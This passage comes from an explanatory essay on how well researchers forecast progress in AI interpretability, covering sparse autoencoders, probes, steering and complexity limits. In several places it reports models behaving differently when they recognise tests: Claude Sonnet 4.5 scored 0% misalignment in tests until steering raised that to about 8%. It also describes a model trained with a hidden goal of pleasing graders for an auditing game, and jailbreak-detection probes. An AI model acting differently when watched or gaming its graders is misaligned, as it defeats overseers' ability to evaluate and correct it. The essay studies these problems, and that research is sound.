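| Training the model against disturbances to the autoencoder's features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the method | 5% | No |

Every event Casper thought more likely than not happened, and none of the others he forecast did. His Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), is about 0.02. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But the first three predictions were easy. Casper noted at the time that other researchers had already done what all three described, and that none of the three would show that the method could compete with alternatives.

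Casper was still disappointed by the paper, and he used a separate formula to measure this. He added one minus his probability for each thing the paper did and subtracted his probability for each thing it didn't do, for a total of −0.74. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected the paper to do 3.74 of the ten things on average, and it did three. If his probabilities were right and the ten outcomes were independent, the number would typically vary by about one in either direction. A shortfall of 0.74 is within that range, so it adds little support for his suspicion that Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", or research that makes a company look safer than it is. His better argument was that the paper didn't compare its edits with any baseline.

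The result also depended on how Casper judged the sixth prediction, which was originally about finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. He had added that this would be useful only if it beat some way of screening the data, but he didn't include that in the prediction. When he marked it, he said the standard was to do this *competitively* and ruled that the paper had not met it. A reader asked why the paper's steering examples weren't a practical task. Casper replied that they were good experiments, but that the researchers had chosen edits that suited the method and hadn't compared them with other techniques. That is a reasonable standard for useful research, but if he had counted the sixth prediction, the paper would have scored +0.26 and beaten his expectations.

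Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, turned the same list into a market with a longer deadline. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen...* would resolve as yes if someone showed publicly by 26 May 2025 that at least eight of the ten could be done on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The first three had already happened, so five of the remaining seven were needed. The market's probability was still 16% in April 2025, which looks high for such a demanding condition with so little time left. Mowshowitz said he presumed it hadn't happened and gave people a few days to argue otherwise. In June he resolved the market as no by default, which was probably correct.

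Casper tried again later in 2024, with eight predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time he included a comparison with baselines in every prediction. He gave the highest probability, 60%, to the paper finding and fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Rohin Shah objected to the phrase "next paper". He said that if his colleagues at Google DeepMind got a good result on any one of the eight, they would probably publish it alone, and they might also publish a paper with negative results or no applications. The outcome would then depend on how a team divided its work into papers, so he recommended using a date instead. Casper's probabilities implied 1.65 successes per paper. He defended that number as not too crazy but conceded that Shah had a point.

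At about the same time, Nanda posted a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, about whether sparse autoencoders or a similar method would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. The forecast stood at 63%, which Casper thought was too low. Nanda's team then tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that ordinary probes did better. This result couldn't settle the question, because a success by anyone else would have been enough, but it was evidence against Casper's view.

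### Amodei's goal for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave no probability, but he came closer to a forecast when he said he would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

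The two statements describe nearly the same achievement, with dates at least three years apart. The words "even very advanced AI" may explain the gap, since models might be much harder to diagnose by 2030. Or 2027 may be an ambitious target for a team, and the later range may be what Amodei expects. Companies often set goals they will probably miss, so scoring this one as a prediction would be unfair. Amodei was also trying to recruit people to the field in the same essay, and a near date helps with that.

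He considered the work urgent because powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was ready. He thought systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also argued that a lead of one or two years over China might decide whether interpretability tools worked by the time they were needed. If he was right, a forecast for interpretability matters mainly in relation to a forecast for AI, because succeeding two years late could be as bad as failing.

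Anthropic has begun using these tools to inspect its main models, including Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on that model, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers then estimated which features had contributed to a given behaviour. In 2022, Nanda had said he hoped for this sort of audit.

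Anthropic has also developed natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable English. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's article, these translations suggested that Claude recognised 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark as a test. In another experiment, Anthropic had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents given the method were better at finding the root cause of the misalignment than agents without it. However, the translations can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researchers read, so findings need independent confirmation.

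This is progress toward the goal, but it doesn't show what share of problems the methods detect. To know whether a method detects *most* problems, researchers need a rough estimate of the total, including the ones they missed. A list of alarming features shows only what the method found. Deliberately misaligned models help because their designers know what is wrong with them, but one such model isn't a sample of the problems that real training produces. The goal also doesn't define "reliably", and "by 2027" could mean the beginning of the year or the end.

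A version that people could score might set the following test, to be completed by 31 December 2027. Outside testers plant one fault in each of 40 models, choosing from at least ten kinds, and mix them with 40 models that have no planted fault. Auditors with interpretability tools must identify at least 30 of the faults with no more than two false alarms, and they must do better than auditors who have the same time and budget but can only talk to the models. These numbers are arbitrary, and Anthropic might reasonably prefer others, but agreeing on numbers beforehand would let everyone know what result counts as failure.

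Other confident statements are even harder to score. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports that Eric Ho, the head of Goodfire, which sells interpretability, predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. He didn't say what "fully" would require. By contrast, Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, which is a kind of forecast but has no date or number. Both men could claim to have been right if researchers in 2028 could explain most of a small model and little of a large one.

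### What the answers reveal about forecasters

Only Casper's first ten predictions, the 200-problem market and Mowshowitz's market have definite answers. Traders in both markets were too optimistic, judging by the last recorded price before the deadline. But a single no after a price of 16% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 16% chance should fail to happen 84% of the time.

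Casper's record is the best of these, but it is weak evidence of his skill. If his probabilities were all exactly right and the outcomes were independent, he had only about a one-in-four chance of getting all ten on the correct side of 50%, so he may have been lucky or too cautious. His probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the seven things he thought unlikely would happen. If their true chances were half as large, that figure would be 59%. This difference favours the lower chances by less than two to one, which is not enough to show that he overestimated them.

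Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could also have done well here by predicting that researchers would repeat what they had done before and achieve nothing new by the deadline. That rule would have given the right answer for all ten of Casper's predictions and for Mowshowitz's market. However, it would miss every breakthrough, which is what people most want to foresee.

It would take roughly 70 or 80 independent forecasts of 20% to tell, with odds of about 20 to 1, whether the events happen 20% of the time or only 10%. Casper's seven unlikely predictions count as fewer than seven independent forecasts because they all depended on what one team decided to put in one paper.

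## How expectations about particular methods compared with results

Researchers rarely make numerical forecasts, but they also reveal their expectations when they choose a method and explain what they hope to do with it. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder. Some of the people who had worked hardest on it predicted that it would outperform other methods on a particular test, then ran the test and published results showing that it did worse.

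### High hopes for sparse autoencoders

Attempts to interpret single neurons had been disappointing, since the same neuron might respond to both academic citations and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and turned its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, for things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

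Anthropic announced the paper in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, which described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". The company hoped that features would eventually let people monitor and steer models from the inside. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on his blog that Anthropic appeared to have made a major breakthrough.

Anthropic expected the method to work on much larger models and hoped the features would be useful. Many people had worried that the method would fail at that scale, but eight months later *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it successfully to Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were often surprisingly abstract. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features responded to lying,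 power-seeking and security holes in code. The team warned readers not to make too much of these, because a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

The headline numbers make the scaling look more complete than it was. The team trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, but some entries were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million word fragments. The dead share was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left roughly 2.7 million live entries in the middle dictionary and 11.7 million in the largest, so about eight times as many entries produced about four times as many live ones. The dictionaries' reconstructions of the model's activations also left up to 35% of the variation unexplained.

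A month later, Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 on 40 billion word fragments, and few of its features were dead. They found that performance improved predictably as autoencoders grew. By mid-2024, the engineering was going about as well as Anthropic had hoped.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, naming scaling them and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presented a design that reproduced activations more accurately for any given number of active features. The team also released hundreds of ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models because the cost of training them had limited research outside industry (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues,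 2024, *Gemma Scope*).

This work improved how well autoencoders copied activations, but nobody knew how good a copy had to be before it was useful. The few practical tests gave mixed results. Conmy and Nanda found a single feature for anger that steered an older model, GPT-2 XL, better than an existing steering direction. When they tried this with weddings, the autoencoder's version was slightly worse. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, because his team was improving a mediocre metric without finding out whether the technique helped with anything.

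### Losing to simpler methods

Researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against the "true" features of a language model, because nobody knows what those are. In early 2025, several teams instead tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished passages that contained a concept from passages that didn't. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

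In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary request while a method pushed it to bring in the concept. Another language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The researchers combined the grades with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Three grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

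| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting the words in the passage | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
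| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, beat the labelled autoencoder features at detecting concepts by a wide margin. The concepts came from a list of labels for those same features, which might have been expected to favour the autoencoders. But the labels were part of the problem, because a language model had written them and many described particular words when the feature might have stood for something more abstract. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they separated labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoders often contained a good feature for the concept under another label. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than the autoencoders, so a direction that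 detects a concept well may be poor for controlling it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the conditions in which autoencoders should help most. Two of the five researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had worked on the technique at Google DeepMind. The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They expected ordinary probes to do better with plenty of clean, balanced data, and autoencoders to do better when data was scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, some training labels were wrong, or the test examples differed from the training examples. In those conditions a probe can easily learn the wrong thing, and building the probe from a few meaningful features might prevent that.

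To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve this researcher's results. An extra option can make results worse, because a method may win on the validation set by luck and then do worse on new data than the method it replaced.

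With plenty of clean data, the imaginary researcher picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average as a result. When data was scarce or unbalanced, autoencoder probes did best on validation more often, for up to 40 tasks, but having them available still didn't meaningfully improve average performance. The researcher can't use a validation set in the same way when its labels are wrong or the test data differs, so the team instead compared a single autoencoder probe with ordinary logistic regression in those two settings. The autoencoder probe didn't help with wrong labels, and it often did worse on the eight datasets with altered test examples, some of which the team had translated into another language.

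### A prediction that came out backwards

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar prediction about a safety task and explained their reasoning in their write-up. The task was to detect users' harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training.

A probe trained to detect harmful requests might pick up an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. If the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions, the probe could learn that a question mark means a request is safe. It would then do well on similar data but fail on harmful questions. The team thought an ordinary probe would be prone to this because it can use every direction in the activations a little. They expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features for ideas like danger or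 violence to learn the real concept and keep working on unfamiliar data.

The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources and with different kinds of disguise. For example, the training set included harmless prompts that asked how many words a dangerous-looking text contained, while the test set included prompts that asked the model to repeat such a text in capital letters. The two sets also used different jailbreaks.

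The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with between five and twenty features were close to perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to have the advantage. The team then adjusted the autoencoders using real chatbot conversations, in case the original ones had missed features that matter in chat, but this closed only about half the gap.

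Another experiment suggests that the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations caused part of the problem. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar data. An autoencoder can therefore seem to preserve nearly everything that matters for a task when tested on familiar data, yet lose information that the probe needs on unfamiliar data.

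The team then found it hard to say what had gone wrong. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary might lack some of the necessary features. Accidental patterns, such as question marks, might also have features of their own, in which case a probe with only a few features could rely on them just as easily. By the end, the researchers doubted the argument behind their failed prediction and weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won.

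They gave research on autoencoders a lower priority because of this result, the work of Wu and Kantamneni, and poor results from attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. They didn't consider this result alone enough reason to change direction. They speculated that the field had invested too much in the technique, but made clear that they didn't think it was useless. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, about the 113-task study, similarly says that a researcher with a promising idea might reasonably keep working toward better autoencoders, but that this is no reason to think the current ones are great.

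Few people, if any, seem to have predicted all this. Even Casper, who had rightly complained about the missing baselines, expected autoencoders or something similar to beat other methods on some practical task within a year.

### What autoencoders were good for

In the same talk, Nanda said sparse autoencoders were "pretty great" when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model and needed hypotheses. Simple probes and steering directions worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

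The question-mark example comes from Google DeepMind's researchers, who found the problem by looking at which autoencoder features best separated their two sets of examples. One feature seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before running the main comparison, so the ordinary probe's near-perfect score partly depended on a correction made using autoencoders, the method it outperformed. They might have found the problem without autoencoders, though, since Kantamneni and colleagues spotted similar faults by reading the passages to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

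The most impressive example is probably an auditing exercise at Anthropic, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden goal in a language model for four teams to find. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users didn't want it. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Three teams worked out the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. This suggests that extra access helped, but we can't tell how much the autoencoders contributed, because the fourth team had no training data either.

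The method is well suited to finding hidden goals because an investigator can't train a probe for a goal nobody has thought of. This advantage is harder to measure than performance on a classification task. Researchers can count how many faults a team finds, but each game takes people days, and someone has to build a new model with a new hidden goal every time.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Researchers can't run the same check on real activations because they don't know the true features. The result is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that a dictionary will list a model's actual concepts, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data.

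In *Steering LLMs?*, however, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to autoencoders. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each site and tested how well those features steered a Gemma model. Features from several sites steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. The autoencoder's sparsity made little difference, which contradicted earlier work.

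This is good evidence that bad labels had hidden some of what autoencoders could do, but it isn't a fair comparison with LoRA. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, while the new features were a selection of the best matches with simple, familiar labels. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

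Newer tools such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also aim at discovery. So do activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Both produce fluent text, which is convenient but introduces a new source of error, because a language model can often guess a plausible answer from context. A convincing test needs facts that are in the activations and that the model writing the text couldn't have guessed.

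### Networks that turned out to be tidier than expected

Some of the field's surprises have been pleasant ones. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic were studying language models with only one or two layers when they found *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the latest word is "Harry", an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". It works like this:

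1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Potter" now carries the information "I came after Harry".
2. When the model reaches the second "Harry", the induction head searches for words with the record "I came after Harry" and finds "Potter".
3. It then copies "Potter" into the prediction of the next word.

The same circuit works on random strings of words, so it isn't a memorised list of names. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

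In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training, in models of many sizes. Nobody seems to have predicted this. During that period the models suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text, enough to leave a visible bump in the curve of training loss. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, don't have the bump. In this case discoveries in two-layer toy models did apply to larger ones, though a sceptic could reasonably have expected otherwise. But the evidence was much stronger for small models, where the researchers could remove the heads and watch the ability disappear. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

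The Othello result is a better test of foresight, because a theory's prediction seemed at first to fail. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to make legal moves without ever seeing a board or the rules, and the researchers asked whether it had also learned to keep track of the board. Probes with an extra layer of computation could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate under 2%, but ordinary linear probes did badly. The model apparently kept track of the board, but it didn't seem to store the board's state as directions, which is how many interpretability researchers expected networks to store concepts.

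In 2023 Nanda found that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. Li's team had asked whether each disc was black or white, while the model kept track of whether it belonged to the player about to move. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model's version is

m = c × t

A linear probe can easily read *m*, whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. On black's turns *m* equals the piece's colour, *c*, but on white's turns it equals −*c*, so over a whole game the two are uncorrelated if each combination is equally common. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even though the model stores the board linearly. Nanda also changed the model's representation of the board by moving its activations along the directions for *m*, and the model's choice of legal moves changed to match.

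People who believed in linear representations could take this as a real success, since their theory had correctly implied that Li's team was missing something. But the episode also shows how such a theory can survive too easily. After a failure, a believer can always look for another way to describe the concept, and nobody counts the searches that find nothing. The intervention made Nanda's version convincing, because a description invented only to rescue the theory probably wouldn't have let him control the model's moves.

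### A simple method for a new problem

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests. The model recognised tests and behaved well in them, so this result does not show that Anthropic had solved alignment.

As Nanda describes it, Anthropic's interpretability researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that direction from the activations while the tests ran. The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The 8% isn't the model's true rate of bad behaviour, because steering only partly removed its awareness of being tested. Any large change to the activations could also make a model behave strangely, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. Even so, the 0% measured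 without steering was not reliable.

Few people would have expected a method as crude as this kind of subtraction to do so well. Researchers had worked on autoencoders for years, partly because they hoped autoencoders would find cleaner directions than subtraction does, but autoencoders didn't beat it here. Nanda meant it as praise when he described what Anthropic did as "incredibly stupid methods".

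The method was old by the field's standards, but it was being applied to a new problem. Nanda points out that nobody could have studied test awareness properly a year earlier, because models weren't good enough at recognizing tests. To predict interpretability's most useful contribution to a safety audit in 2025, a forecaster in 2023 would have had to predict a new way for audits to fail, and knowing more about interpretability methods wouldn't have helped much.

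### From a messy circuit to a small one

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A person could get the answer, "Mary", with a one-line rule, which is to pick the name that appears only once, but the circuit the team found used 26 attention heads. Some copied the right name, others made it less likely, and a few mattered only when the researchers disabled the main ones.

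A one-line rule took 26 heads, but Gao's team found far smaller circuits for similarly complex behaviour in its weight-sparse models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says a person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day. The smaller circuits count against the otherwise reasonable conclusion that language models are this complicated throughout and that fully explaining a large one would be hopeless.

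So at least some of the mess came from how people usually train models rather than from the tasks. A pessimist could not have known this from the 2022 result alone. But Gao's team avoided the mess by building new, very expensive models, and it's still unclear how much of this applies to ordinary ones. Gao guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models. He also thinks the field could reach a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, if it finds good metrics and improves its scores on them. He gives no date, so this forecast, too, will be difficult to prove wrong.

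### Could anyone have known?

People predicted the progress of sparse autoencoders well when they extended a measured trend. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, about as smoothly as the curves implied. Predictions of how useful this improvement would make the autoencoders were poor, and there was no curve to base them on. The argument that they would be useful sounded sensible, and experts who had spent a year or more on the technique believed it.

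The failure was easier to discover than to predict. Probes and steering directions already existed in 2023, and a comparison on a small model would not have needed a 34-million-feature dictionary. *AxBench* appeared 15 months after the first Anthropic paper. Some of that delay was unavoidable because researchers had to wait for good public autoencoders for models worth testing, but they could have run smaller versions of these tests much earlier. A funder in early 2024 would probably have learned more by paying for a small test than by asking ten experts to predict the result.

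The results only partly support pessimists about complicated methods. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" after Nanda's team changed direction. He has a better claim to have foreseen it than most people, since he says his doubts led him to leave interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems. But doubting a field is much less specific than predicting which of two probes will work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The same general pessimism would also have led someone to expect, wrongly, no clear representation of the board in the Othello model and no tidy circuits in Gao's.

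Outcomes also look more obvious once people know them. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told how it ended rated that ending more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Smith and colleagues, who knew both methods very well, expected an autoencoder to beat a simple probe, so the opposite result wasn't obvious beforehand, even if it seems so now.

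People are also more likely to remember results that surprised them, such as induction heads and the Othello board, than methods that performed about as well as expected. We therefore can't use these examples to estimate how often expectations in the field turn out wrong. That would require a list of methods drawn up before anyone knew the results, and no such list seems to exist.

The published record is biased toward successes. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers showing that autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. Smith and colleagues published their results as an informal post because they didn't think the material would make a good paper. A newcomer reading the literature in 2024 would have seen many more successes than failures, and some of the field's optimism may have reflected which results researchers chose to write up.

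Neither team seems to have published its prediction before running its experiments, so readers have to trust the teams' accounts of what they expected. That's fairly safe here, because people who misremember their forecasts usually remember being right, and both teams reported being wrong.

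## Technical arguments for expecting success or failure

The record of past forecasts is short, and experts have often been wrong about which methods would be useful. Another way to judge the field's prospects is to ask whether something about neural networks makes them especially hard or easy to understand. Optimists and pessimists both make such arguments, but most apply to only one or two of the possible definitions of success.

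### Whether an explanation can be short enough

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give the size of advanced models as a reason to doubt that the research will succeed. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. They take this to mean about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is less than a billionth of a terabyte. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

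Some skeptics think a summary of how a model works would leave out the wrong things. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones. The skeptics mention a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation must have been missing something.

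The weakest premise is that one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once, since nobody understands an airliner that way. Greenblatt had in mind explanations that people would query instead of memorising, so they would need to be only about 1,000 times shorter than the model. That is a million times less compression than Hendrycks and Hiscott ask for. Some of a model's bulk may also be stored facts, which needn't lengthen the explanation much, just as a telephone directory's length doesn't make it harder to explain how to look up a number. A narrow question, such as whether the model currently believes it is being tested, can have a short answer even if the model has no short description.

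This reply works less well for questions about whether a model *ever* does something because, as Shah argued, an exception could be anywhere. The argument from size is therefore strong against full understanding by one person, fairly strong against guarantees that cover every input, and weak against detectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change properties such as honesty. They compare it to meteorology, where nobody predicts the weather by tracing every molecule. Representation engineering is a non-mechanistic kind of interpretability. Hendrycks has worked on it himself, so he isn't a neutral judge between the two kinds.

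### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it might take too long. A network with 100 neurons has 2^100, or about 10^30, sets of neurons, and any of them could be the circuit behind some behaviour. A computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A cleverer method might avoid checking most of them, and computational complexity theory studies when such methods can exist.

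Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms a large part of the models behind chatbots. One of their problems, MLSC, starts with a network M, a single input x and a size limit. The task is to find a circuit C within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, so that C(x) = M(x), or to report that there isn't one. They prove this theorem:

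> If MLSC is polynomial-time tractable then P = NP.

A problem is polynomial-time tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and if they are right, no polynomial-time method solves MLSC for every network. Many related problems are at least as hard, and using a shallow network or accepting an approximate answer doesn't reliably help.

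However, the theorem is about the worst case. It would still hold if the only hard networks were ones built to encode a difficult logic puzzle, and training may rarely produce such networks. Finding weights that fit a set of data is also intractable in the worst case, even for tiny networks, yet engineers routinely train enormous ones. Adolfi and colleagues reply that it makes sense to start with the worst case because so little is known about which networks are easy. They also point to experiments in which existing methods give conflicting results or find circuits that don't match the model. This is some evidence that real networks are hard, but bad methods would also give conflicting results on easy problems.

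Researchers can also settle for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. To find one, they can order all the neurons in a list and remove them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron causes the failure. Halving the search range each time locates such a point in about 30 tests, even among a billion neurons. However, the circuit may also contain any number of useless neurons.

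Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a stronger guarantee, which is that a circuit matches the network over a whole continuous region of inputs and not only on the examples someone tried. For every input z in the region, they require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_G is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's output with everything outside the circuit fixed, and δ is the largest difference they will accept. Their program places the circuit and the network side by side, gives them the same input, and uses existing verification software to prove that the outputs stay close. They tested it on standard vision models from verification research. Circuits that they found by sampling could stop matching the network after an arbitrarily small change to the input, while theirs came with a proof.

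The proofs require a lot of computation. To make sure that no single component is superfluous, Hadad and colleagues' method may need a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components, or on the order of a million for 1,000 components. Computational complexity is therefore a serious obstacle to finding exact circuits and proving guarantees for large models. It has almost no bearing on probes and steering, because neither requires finding a circuit.

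### When several explanations fit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a toy network that also shows how several explanations can fit equally well. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise. The pairs cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

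There are 64 possible sets of components, and 16 of them give the right output on every input when used alone. Five of those 16 contain no smaller set that also works. One is v₁ by itself, which suggests that the network copies x₂. The other four each combine one of v₂ and v₃ with one of v₄ and v₅, which suggests that the network mixes the two inputs and then removes x₁. Testing these five circuits in isolation cannot show which account is right, because they all give the right output every time.

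Researchers have found the same ambiguity in small trained networks. Even after they chose one algorithm, more than one part of a network could match it perfectly. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits in language models, where analysing a model in different ways can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

The best reply is that researchers can do more than test circuits in isolation. If they remove v₁ from the toy network and leave everything else running, including v₂ and v₄, the output is always 0, which the "mix and remove" account doesn't predict. If they remove only v₂, the output is wrong whenever x₁ is 1, which the "copy" account doesn't predict. These two simple experiments are enough to show that both accounts are incomplete, and the correct explanation has to include the cancellation.

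Nobody knows how many experiments are enough to confirm an explanation of a large model. Two explanations can fit every test and still give different predictions for untried inputs, so this uncertainty matters greatly for full understanding and for any claim about such inputs. It matters much less for a detector, because if three different internal signals all reveal that a model is lying, an auditor can use whichever is most convenient.

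### When other parts compensate

Self-repair causes a related problem. If a backup takes over whenever the main component fails, disabling either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much as before even after losing entire layers, and infer that studying individual components reveals less than studying the organisation between them.

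Researchers can sometimes prevent backup components from compensating when they disable part of a network. They record the activations from a normal run, disable one component, and hold later components at their recorded values, which shows what the disabled component contributed directly. This works because a network, unlike a brain, can repeat exactly the same run many times. It doesn't help much with permanently removing a dangerous ability, because the backup components can still compensate once the model is in use. Redundancy makes ambitious interpretability work and reliable editing harder, but it can make detection easier, since there may be several copies of the information to find.

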